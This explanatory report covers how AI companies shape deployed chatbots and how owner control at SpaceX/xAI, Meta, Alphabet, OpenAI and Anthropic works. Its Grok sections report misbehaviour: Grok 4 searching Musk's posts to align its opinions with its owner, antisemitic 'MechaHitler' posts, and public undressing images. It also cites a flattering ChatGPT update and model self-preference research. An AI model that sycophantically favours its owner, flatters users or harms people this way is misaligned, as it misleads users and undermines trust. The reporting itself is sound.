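# Owner control over deployed AI models, and the safety checks inside AI companies

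## How a deployed model's behaviour is set and who governs its maker

A deployed model is an AI model in use by the public, by customers or by the staff of the company that made it. The best-known ones come from OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Meta AI) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. These companies run their chatbots mostly on computers they control, so they can change a chatbot's behaviour after release for every user at once. In some of these companies, one person or a small group of founders has owner control, meaning the votes or the position to order such a change and replace anyone who refuses. Boards, trusts, committees and safety staff may limit this control, but their powers differ a good deal from company to company.

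### Where a company shapes a model

The model behind a chatbot first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The company chooses that text and can give some of it more weight. Snoswell, a researcher in AI accountability, writes in the explainer *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that OpenAI showed Wikipedia to its early model GPT-3 up to six times more than other datasets because it rated Wikipedia's quality higher. Pre-training is the slowest stage to change, since a new run usually takes months and a large engineering team. Outsiders learn little about the data beyond what the company volunteers. Musk publicly asked users of X, his social network, for "politically incorrect" but true facts to train Grok on, but Snoswell could not establish whether xAI used them.

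In the next stage, fine-tuning, staff write a manual describing the answers they want, human raters or other AI systems score the model's responses against it, and further training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring responses. A round typically takes weeks and involves guideline writers, raters, engineers and testers. The manuals are mostly internal. The public knows that xAI told its human "AI tutors" to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" because the news site Business Insider obtained the instructions.

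OpenAI does publish a higher-level document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and no message in a conversation can override them. Next come OpenAI's own system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users, and last, defaults that context alone can override. In October 2026, OpenAI regrouped the text around five values, a revision it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) comparison of the two versions, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revision left the red lines as they were and the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

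OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an open internal process for writing the Spec. Any employee may propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and a broad group from research, product, safety, legal and other functions approves the final version. One person would find it hard to make a change unnoticed under that process. But this is the company's own description, and it does not explain who prevails when the approvers disagree with each other or with the chief executive. The Spec also sets a target for how models should behave, usually up to three months ahead of what they currently do, and training can lag behind it.

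The system prompt, the standing text instructions that the company places before every conversation, is much quicker to alter because changing it doesn't require retraining the model. In the summer of 2025 xAI was updating Grok's daily. Anthropic changes its prompts less often. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the software developer Willison (2026) keeps an archive that includes two prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5, one from October 2025 and one from January 2026, with no new model in between. The archive also contains a long passage against reproducing song lyrics, which Anthropic added to a new model's prompt within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Willison doubts that the timing was a coincidence.

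One person with access to the right file may be able to change a model's prompt unless the company enforces a review, and even a review can be bypassed. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, in May 2025, someone at xAI got round the company's code review to make Grok push a political claim. The newsletter contrasts that edit with a more controlled method that Anthropic used in 2024. Anthropic located the features inside Claude that represent the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, which made the chatbot bring up the bridge constantly but took far more work than typing a sentence.

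Prompts give only crude control over a model's behaviour. *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, argues that prompts change a model's style but not its substance, and that nobody can test them properly because no engineer can foresee every input. The second point is stronger. A prompt can plainly add an opinion on a chosen subject, but it is bad at keeping that opinion to the conversations where it belongs.

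Outsiders can sometimes read the prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) recorded that Anthropic and xAI published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not do so for their frontier systems. However, Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, or the text it adds when a user switches on features such as memory or web search. A published prompt also does not prove which prompt is running. In July 2025 xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts on a line in Grok's instructions, but Willison found that the line appeared nowhere in xAI's published prompt history.

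OpenAI instead relies on a promise that users have no direct way to check. The 2025 Model Spec acknowledges that OpenAI may insert system messages without outside developers knowing that they exist or what they contain. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI has committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity.

Filters are separate from the model. They can be simple rules or small language models, and they can block a question before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. A small team can add a rule in hours or days. The user sees only a refusal and usually cannot tell whether the filter or the model produced it.

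Tools and search sources are easier to overlook. A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a web search. The company decides which tools the model has, how to describe them to it, and which sources the search returns. The Model Spec gives text returned by a tool no authority to instruct the model, but the model still uses facts from that text in its answer. In a day, a few engineers could remove a newspaper from the search results and shift the model's answers on many subjects without changing the model or its prompt. Outsiders would struggle to notice. Willison got Claude to list its tools and their descriptions by asking, but a list of tools does not show how a search engine ranks its sources.

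The last step is the decision to release the model, which doesn't affect the public until someone with authority puts it into service. The decision is quick, though the testing before it can take weeks. Most large developers have published rules, known as safety frameworks, on when to hold a model back. A handful of senior people normally decide, using evidence that many others have gathered. Companies don't announce every update. Platformer attributes a period in April 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter its users to an unannounced update, and reports that companies also withdraw old models without notice. Once the old version is gone, nobody outside the company can compare it with the new one.

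### The same change by prompt and by retraining

Consider an invented company, Harrow, whose chatbot has 40 million users. Its owner, Ms Vale, wants more favourable answers about herself.

One engineer can do the job by adding two sentences to the chatbot's prompt, telling it to begin with Ms Vale's achievements when a user asks about her and to treat press criticism of her as disputed. Within minutes of the engineer saving the file, every new conversation starts with the new text. That afternoon users notice the chatbot praising Ms Vale in answers about other executives, so the engineer narrows the wording. Anybody can read the two sentences if Harrow publishes its prompts in full. Otherwise, a user may still get the chatbot to recite them, although chatbots also make up such text. Deleting the sentences reverses the change within minutes.

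To make the change by retraining, Harrow's policy staff add a line to the raters' manual saying that an answer scores lower if it repeats unproved criticism of Ms Vale. The company then collects 20,000 judgements on pairs of answers. At three minutes each, these take 1,000 hours, or one working week for 25 raters. Engineers train the model on the results, testers check that nothing else has become worse, and an executive approves the release. By then a month has passed and perhaps 40 people have seen the instruction, but the finished model doesn't contain it as readable text. An outsider could detect the change only by asking the old and new versions the same questions, provided Harrow still offers the old one. To undo the change, Harrow must bring back the earlier model or train again.

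The quick route needs very few willing people but leaves a text behind. The slow route hides the result better but involves many people, any of whom might object or leak. That protection is weaker if Harrow uses an AI system to do the scoring, because it then no longer needs the 25 raters, and a few engineers can do the rest.

### Who appoints and dismisses whom

Company law determines who those engineers answer to. The examples here follow Delaware company law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic; other US states' laws differ in detail.

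A shareholder owns part of a company and usually has votes in proportion to the shares held, which are used to elect the board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, and it may consist of a single person. The board normally chooses the chief executive and other senior officers, unless the company's bylaws provide another way. The textbook publisher Lumen Learning counts selecting and removing officers among a director's main responsibilities. The chief executive runs the company day to day and, through managers, hires the people who write prompts and train models.

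Managers can dismiss an engineer, the chief executive can dismiss the managers, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. Shareholders have no right, as shareholders, to edit a system prompt, but they have power because they choose the directors, who choose the chief executive, who gives the orders.

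A company's charter, its founding document, can change this line of authority in several ways. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can ordinarily remove them only for cause. The charter can give a particular class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. It can also give one director more votes than another. Some companies issue super-voting shares, which carry a larger share of the votes than of the company's value. One person can be the largest holder of votes, a director and the chief executive at the same time. The board can still legally dismiss that person as chief executive, but he or she can then replace the board.

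Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes two classes of shares that carry votes but no claim on profits. One class belongs to a trust and lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single share of the other class gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

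A nonprofit can also control a company that has shareholders, though the nonprofit itself has none and its directors commonly choose their own successors. The OpenAI Foundation is the main example. After a restructuring in October 2025, it held 26% of the company, OpenAI Group, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. It nevertheless has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the agreement that accompanied the restructuring, ties this control to one class of shares, so it lasts only while the nonprofit keeps them. *November Update*, from Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had fought the original restructuring plan, points out that only the nonprofit can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them.

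The OpenAI Foundation, the company's parent, can supervise it only as independently as the Foundation's own directors allow. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. The eighth, Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation has since added a director, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who is also a non-voting observer on the company's board.

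### The public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions require directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in the charter. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation may consider the public, customers or staff only to the extent that this also benefits the shareholders financially. The law firm Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* describes the form as having spread from a niche into the mainstream since Delaware introduced it in 2013, but courts have seldom had to interpret it.

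In July 2026, a Delaware court dismissed a suit by shareholders of MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. The company was short of cash and had accepted a rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders argued that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. When an ordinary corporation sells control, Delaware courts expect its directors to seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as Revlon after the case that established it. The court held that this rule cannot apply to directors who are legally required to balance other interests as well. An analysis by the law firm Cooley, *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), notes that the judge left open whether a modified form of close scrutiny might apply in a later case.

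For an AI company, this means that directors who turn down money for the sake of safety have more legal protection than they would in an ordinary corporation. Directors who favour money over safety receive the same deference. A decision satisfies the law if the directors are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if it is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

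Enforcement is also narrow. Directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty enforceable in court. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public purpose every two years, but only to shareholders unless its charter or bylaws require more. Since 2020, Delaware has also let companies drop the status without a supermajority vote. The form gives directors room to refuse an order or an offer but does little to make them do so.

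Harrow's engineer can decline to add the two sentences, but her manager can give the task to someone else. If the manager declines too, the chief executive can find another manager. The board can stop the chief executive, but whoever holds the votes can change the board. If Ms Vale is chief executive and also holds the votes, she can replace any manager or director who refuses. A trust, a nonprofit parent or a safety committee matters to the extent that it lets someone refuse a change they think unsafe or improper and make the refusal hold.

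## What owner control is

Owner control is the ability of a person or small group, through votes, a position in the company, or both, to decide how a company's models behave and to replace anyone who refuses. Both abilities are required. Many people at an AI company can decide how a model behaves, but most of them answer to someone who could reverse the decision or dismiss them. A large shareholder may help to replace directors but have no say over how the models behave. The people who can be replaced must include the directors, so a person does not have owner control if the board can refuse their orders and keep its seats.

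Owner control is defined as an ability, so a person can have it without ever using it. A group has it only while its members agree. For example, two founders who together hold a majority of votes lose it on any question they disagree on.

### Votes, office and informal authority

Owner control draws on votes, executive office and informal authority. One person often has all of these, but they work differently.

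Voting power alone is a slow way to change a chatbot. If Ms Vale, the owner of the fictional company Harrow, had votes but no position at the company, she would have to work through the board and a chief executive willing to order the change.

Executive office is quicker, since as chief executive Ms Vale could order the change directly. But the board can normally take the office away.

Informal authority is staff's willingness to follow someone further than that person's position requires. It can come from founding the company, technical reputation or fear. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as "highly dependent" on Elon Musk and presents Grok as built on his "mission to enable humanity to understand the universe". An employee deciding how Grok should treat a disputed subject may well consider what Musk would think, even if nobody has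 mentioned him. Informal authority makes orders easier to give and harder to refuse, but it doesn't give anyone the power to remove a person from a job, so the definition includes only votes and office.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Super-voting shares let a founder sell most of a company and keep most of the votes. Suppose that one person holds all the ten-vote shares, that everyone else holds one-vote shares, and that the founder's shares are a fraction *x* of the total. The founder then has 10*x* votes for every 1 − *x* held by the others, and has a majority when

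10*x* > 1 − *x*, which means *x* > 1/11, or about 9.1%.

In a company with 1,100 shares, a founder with 100 ten-vote shares has 1,000 votes, the same as the owners of the other 1,000 shares, which carry one vote each. If the founder's shares carry *k* votes each, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all shares for a majority of the votes, which is about 9.1% with ten-vote shares and 4.8% with twenty-vote shares. Founders and insiders at US technology firms typically get ten or even twenty votes a share, according to Fortune (2026), and companies usually defend this as a way to let founders pursue a longer-term vision.

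Shares with no votes lower the threshold further, because a company can sell them without diluting the founder's votes. Alphabet, the parent company of Google, has a large class of them. In mid-2026, its ten-vote shares made up 6.9% of all its shares and about one eighth of those that can vote, but carried 58.9% of the votes. Anthropic's founders need only their single special share for a majority on general matters.

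A holder may not need half of all the votes, since some shareholders don't vote. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, directors win election with a majority of the voting power present at the meeting. Shareholders with 91.3% of the votes took part in June 2026, so anyone with about 46% of the total could have decided the result alone.

Super-voting shares usually become ordinary shares when their holder sells them. At SpaceX this happens automatically, except when the shares go to family members, certain trusts or some other recipients. If other insiders sell and the founder does not, the founder gains a larger portion of the votes without buying any shares.

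### Who has the votes at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on the stock market in June. The company's filing puts Musk at 82.3% of the votes after the listing if the banks handling the sale used their full option to buy another 83 million shares, which SpaceX later announced they had done. Press reports give 82.4%, the filing's figure if the banks did not use the option. Another published figure, 84.4%, includes 350 million shares that Musk could obtain by exercising stock options. The 85% in Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* matches his share of the votes before the sale, with the stock options included.

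Nearly all of these votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Musk controls about 92% of the class. About 1.3 billion of his Class B shares will become fully his only if SpaceX meets performance and other conditions, but he can already vote them. Without them he would still have about 78% of the votes. His economic stake is much smaller, at 48.4% according to an August disclosure reported in The Standard's *Musk discloses 484pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*.

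A second rule protects his control even if he sells most of his shares. As long as one Class B share exists, Class B holders vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected to this rule in a letter to the company, describing it as independent of the ten-vote shares and reinforcing them (CII, 2026).

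The rule adds little today because Musk can already elect every director, but it would matter if he sold a large part of his stake. According to the filing's share counts, other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk would need only slightly more than that for a majority of the class. He could then own as little as about 3.6% of the company, with 22% of its total votes, and still choose most of the board.

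He would also keep his positions, because under SpaceX's charter only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive. Wang and Binnie, the Reuters reporters who first described the clause, called this effectively a vote by Musk on himself. "This provision is not common," the Harvard corporate law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. He explained that boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board.

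The difference could matter for a deployed model. At an ordinary founder-controlled company, the board could dismiss the founder and appoint someone who restores the model's old system prompt the same day. The founder could undo this only after replacing the directors. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk. Its shareholders can also act by written consent, without a meeting or advance notice, so Musk can replace uncooperative directors by signing a document.

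Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is strong but more conventional. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report, lists about 2,196 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares in late April. The ten-vote shares therefore carry 60.9% of the votes and make up 13.5% of all shares, though Zuckerberg may not own all of them. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of the investor network PRI, puts his share of the votes above 61%, but it may rest on an older share count. Either way, he holds a majority of the votes, as Meta warns investors in a passage quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. ICCR was supporting a proposal that Meta publish its voting results separately for each class of share. Without that breakdown, outsiders can only estimate how many of the other shareholders opposed him.

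Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had 52.7% of the votes at the June 2026 annual meeting of the company, which makes the Gemini models. All ten shareholder proposals failed. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) names both men as candidates for the board, alongside chief executive Sundar Pichai.

| | SpaceX | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main AI model or assistant | Grok | Meta AI | Gemini |
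| Who has most of the votes | Elon Musk | Mark Zuckerberg | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together |
| Approximate share of votes, 2026 | 82% | 61% | 53% |
| Position | Chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman | Chief executive and chairman | Directors |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Class B holders, in effect Musk | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |

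Musk and Zuckerberg can give an order to staff directly. Page and Brin would ordinarily go through Pichai. If he refused, they would need to agree with each other, win over or replace the board, and have it appoint someone else. They have owner control when they act together, but using it against resistance would take longer and attract more attention.

### Controlled companies and the duties that remain

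Stock exchanges require most listed companies to have some directors who are independent of management. Nasdaq relaxes these rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, or a group acting together, has more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company doesn't need a majority of independent directors, fully independent committees to choose board candidates and set executives' pay, or annual reviews of how those committees perform. SpaceX has told investors that it will use some of these exemptions and may use others later.

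A company with this status can have a less independent board but does not have to. At Meta, 11 of the 12 board candidates in 2026 counted as independent, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*. Independent directors may well question a chief executive more freely than employees would. But all 11 need Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board, so their independence does not give them a veto.

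Several legal duties remain whatever the exchange allows. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Musk owes it duties of care and loyalty as a director and officer. Its charter shields directors and officers from paying damages for many mistakes, but not for disloyalty, intentional misconduct or taking an improper personal benefit. The company has also committed to having its audit committee review most deals worth more than $120,000 in which Musk or his close relatives have a significant interest. Committee members with a stake in a deal must not take part in the decision. Delaware courts also apply a duty of loyalty to controlling shareholders, mainly when they do business with the company they control.

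Enforcing these duties at SpaceX would be difficult. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder or group must hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Texas law also presumes that directors and officers acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder must overcome that presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act outside the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws rule out class actions and jury trials in such disputes. Courts could still strike down some of these provisions, as SpaceX acknowledges, but a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas corporation.

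These duties mostly concern money, and apply most clearly when an owner sells something to the company at an inflated price or takes its property. If Musk told staff to make Grok more favourable to his political views, he could present this as a product decision, and a shareholder would struggle to prove fraud or a knowing breach of law. Company law therefore does little to stop an owner from changing a model's behaviour for reasons other than personal profit.

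### Management, influence and outside leverage

Ordinary managers also decide how models behave. Harrow's head of product might order shorter answers and reassign an engineer who refuses. She does not have owner control, because the chief executive can reverse her decision and dismiss her. The board can normally do the same to a chief executive who holds few votes.

A founder who has sold his shares and left may still have considerable influence over the company. Former colleagues may take his calls, and some may agree with him that the chatbot has become too cautious. But he has to persuade them each time, because those who disagree can ignore him and keep their jobs.

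Investors can have leverage without control. Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI, for example, does not let it appoint directors. A large investor can refuse to provide more money, and a supplier can threaten to withhold computing power. The company can accept the loss and keep its policy, although one short of cash may feel it has no choice.

Governments can exert pressure as customers and as regulators. The US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business, according to Semafor. Regulators can sometimes penalize the owner personally. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, charged Musk with misleading investors by tweeting that he might take his car company, Tesla, private. He paid $20 million to settle and stepped down as Tesla's chairman, as recounted in *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026),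 but the SEC did not gain the power to choose his successor or run the company. Customer pressure and fines fall well short of owner control. A government would come much closer to it if it could legally dictate a model's answers and replace the managers who refused.

### Two hard cases

The first hard case is a chief executive who holds few votes but whom the board cannot in practice remove. Suppose customers, lenders and senior engineers would all leave with her. The directors could legally dismiss her, but doing so might destroy the company.

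Musk has complained of having too little say at Tesla, but he also said on an earnings call that he did not want so much control that the board couldn't fire him if he went "crazy", according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public*. Tesla's board can fire him, at least on paper. A merger with SpaceX could make that power moot by giving him 56% of the votes, an estimate reported by Mullick (2026) in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could provide 56% voting control for Elon Musk*. In early December 2026 the two companies had not agreed on terms, and any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

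Under the definition, whether a chief executive has owner control depends largely on whether such a board is unwilling or unable to act. Directors who could dismiss her but prefer not to are still a check, since they may change their minds if she orders something they find intolerable. If she can count on driving out any directors who oppose her, she has owner control through her office, however few shares she owns. Outsiders can't tell the two situations apart until a board tries to dismiss her. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days, but one failed dismissal does not prove that every later one would fail. This kind of control depends on the loyalty of other people, who can withdraw it without selling shares or changing the charter. It is therefore less secure than Musk's control of SpaceX, and it does not appear in company filings.

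The second hard case is an owner who never gives orders. Imagine that Ms Vale has all of Harrow's votes but has never mentioned the chatbot. An engineer notices that it repeats press criticism of her, guesses that she would dislike this, and softens the answers.

Ms Vale has owner control, because she could have ordered the change and replaced anyone who refused. But that doesn't show that she ordered it. The engineer may have guessed wrong about what she wanted, and she may be embarrassed when she finds out. Her response is better evidence of her wishes than the edit. If she learns of the change and leaves it in place, she has adopted it. She would also be using owner control if she had it reversed and told staff not to protect her.

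The engineer's motive matters too. If she would have made the same edit after Ms Vale had sold all her shares, she was acting out of personal admiration or her own idea of fairness. If she made it to protect her job, Ms Vale's voting power influenced the chatbot even though Ms Vale gave no instruction. Such cases are hard to investigate because there may be no message or meeting to find. They are also hard for colleagues to prevent, because a rule that lets staff refuse improper orders doesn't help when nobody has given one. A mandatory review of every prompt change would be more likely to catch the edit, provided the reviewer was not making the same guess about what Ms Vale wanted.

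## Owners directing model behaviour: Grok and Meta's chatbots

Elon Musk's voting power and positions let him order changes to Grok, but they do not show that he ordered any particular one. Between February 2025 and December 2026, the chatbot repeatedly behaved in ways that matched his opinions or interests. People often confuse three common explanations for this. Musk may have given an order. An employee may have changed the chatbot without approval. Or the model may have learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred, without anyone asking for this behaviour, that it should agree with him.

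If someone ordered the change, there would be messages or witnesses, and staff would have no reason to hide it from management. If an employee acted alone, there would be an edit that nobody had approved. If the model inferred the behaviour, there would be no edit, and the behaviour would appear mainly when the model was reasoning about its identity. xAI's internal records could settle most of these cases, but outsiders have had to work mainly from the company's statements, its published prompts, Grok's answers and Musk's posts.

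### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

About a week after xAI released Grok 3, several X users noticed a new line in its system prompt, which anyone could read at the time. The line instructed Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed that it was genuine. He said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to Babuschkin, the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

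The quick removal is consistent with an employee acting alone. Staff also had reason to worry about what Grok wrote about the two men, since xAI had just patched Grok after it told users that both deserved the death penalty. However, the only direct evidence about Musk's part comes from Babuschkin, who worked for him. Even if Babuschkin was right, the employee may have been guessing at what Musk would like, as Harrow's engineer did when she softened criticism of Ms Vale.

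Babuschkin said the system had worked as it should, because the open prompt let users catch the mistake. But they caught it only after the line was live. By his account, one person had been able to change what Grok told the public about the company's owner without anyone else's agreement. The effect did not last, and when Nolan later asked Grok the question, it replied that Musk amplifies disinformation.

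### May 2025: the "white genocide" replies

At about 3.15am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours, the account responded to unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, and another about the streaming service HBO Max changing its name. The replies stopped the same day, and many were deleted.

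xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer, and then blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change broke company policy but did not name the person responsible.

The time of the edit and the bypassed code review suggest one person acting without permission. A chief executive would not normally need to get round his own company's review, though going through it would have created witnesses. The evidence pointing to Musk is circumstantial. He often posted about violence against white South Africans and did so again the day after the incident. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta contrasts his silence about Grok with his reaction in 2024, when Google's image generator produced pictures of Asian Nazi soldiers. Musk publicly accused Google of racist programming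 and said that a senior Google executive had spent an hour on the phone reassuring him. His opinions and his silence suggest a motive but don't show that he gave an order. Inference by the model is the weakest explanation, because xAI confirmed that somebody had edited the prompt.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to problems with Grok's answers. It then published prompts for both the Grok assistant and the Grok account on X in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. DiResta had called for more: a record of every version, disclosure when a company adjusts a model because of the news or an executive's decision, and audit trails for what the model produces.

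A review can stop an employee from making a change, but it is a weaker check on Musk because he can replace the reviewer. Publication helps more against an owner because it exposes the change, although readers can't tell from the published file who asked for it.

### July 2025: the prompt edits and the antisemitic posts

In June 2025, a user complained on X that Grok was too progressive after it said that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused the chatbot of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*.

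Over the July 4 holiday weekend, xAI changed Grok's published prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the new text told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. A version from about two months earlier had only warned Grok against automatically deferring to the media or mainstream authorities.

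At about 11pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI made a second change, updating code that fed instructions to the Grok account on X. The company said the update restored some old instructions by mistake. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and later said the update had been in use for 16 hours. It apologised and explained the incident at the end of the week (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

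xAI's engineers looked for the cause by experiment, including removing parts of the instructions to see what changed. They blamed three lines. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who were politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. In a hateful thread, Grok therefore imitated the hate. Musk's own explanation, the day after the posts, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

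Willison found those lines missing from xAI's published prompts. He had at first suspected the edits that xAI did publish. He also relays an objection from another developer, Ian Bicking, that a small change to a system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. If Bicking is right, xAI must also have trained or filtered Grok more loosely than its competitors did their models.

The published edits are the best evidence in the Grok record of an owner directing a model. Musk complained about a type of answer and promised to change it, and the company then changed the prompt in the direction he wanted. In a similar but even quicker case, Musk said he would "fix that by morning" after Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns, according to Here & Now's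 *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

These sequences don't show who wrote each line or what Musk told the writers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, wrote at the time that it was unclear whether Musk was behind the edits. But when a chief executive publicly promises to change an answer and it then changes as he wished, the simplest explanation is that he told someone to change it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the antisemitic posts, which embarrassed Musk and the company. No public evidence suggests that he ordered them, and xAI blamed neither him nor a rogue employee.

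The company continued with this approach. On 11 July it told Grok to be more independent and not to trust the mainstream media blindly. On 15 July it restored an earlier prompt that permitted politically incorrect answers.

### Grok 4 looks up Musk's views

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on the night after the antisemitic posts. Within two days, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Grok displayed its searches, so anyone could check. Willison reproduced the behaviour by asking which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requesting a one-word answer. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject. Others saw the same with abortion and US immigration, but not with a question about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*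 (2025).

The visible prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk, and for controversial topics it called for sources representing all sides. Willison concluded that Grok probably drew on the facts that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide when asked for its own. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments for and against, which fits this explanation.

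xAI gave much the same explanation. Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, the company said, and looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with them. By 13 July a note in the prompt described this as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and said that xAI was working on a fix to the model itself. By 15 July the prompt told Grok that its answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. The public correction had taken about five days, much longer than in February or May, when staff could simply delete a line.

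Experiments on other models support the idea that identity alone can have this effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that when researchers told models, truthfully or falsely, which model they were, the models preferred the company that went with the assigned identity. Those told they were Kingo, an invented model, preferred Ramp AI, the invented company said to have trained it. Preferences between chief executives shifted in the same way, although their fame also mattered.

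Inference is therefore the best-supported explanation for Grok 4's searches. It isn't certain, because an instruction could have been missing from the published prompt, as the three lines behind the antisemitic posts were that same week. Willison noted that xAI copied its prompts to the public repository by hand and urged the company to automate this. Training could also have rewarded agreement with Musk without anyone at xAI intending it.

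This kind of inference serves the owner without an order, and reviewing edits can't catch it because no one has edited anything. It can also go against what the owner says he wants. Musk had promoted Grok 4 as maximally truth-seeking, but its repeated searches for his posts made that claim harder to believe.

### The sexualised images of early 2026

In December 2025, xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to a later lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Users soon began replying to photographs on X with requests to undress the people in them, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites one analysis that put the rate at about 6,700 images an hour. Some of the images appeared to show children.

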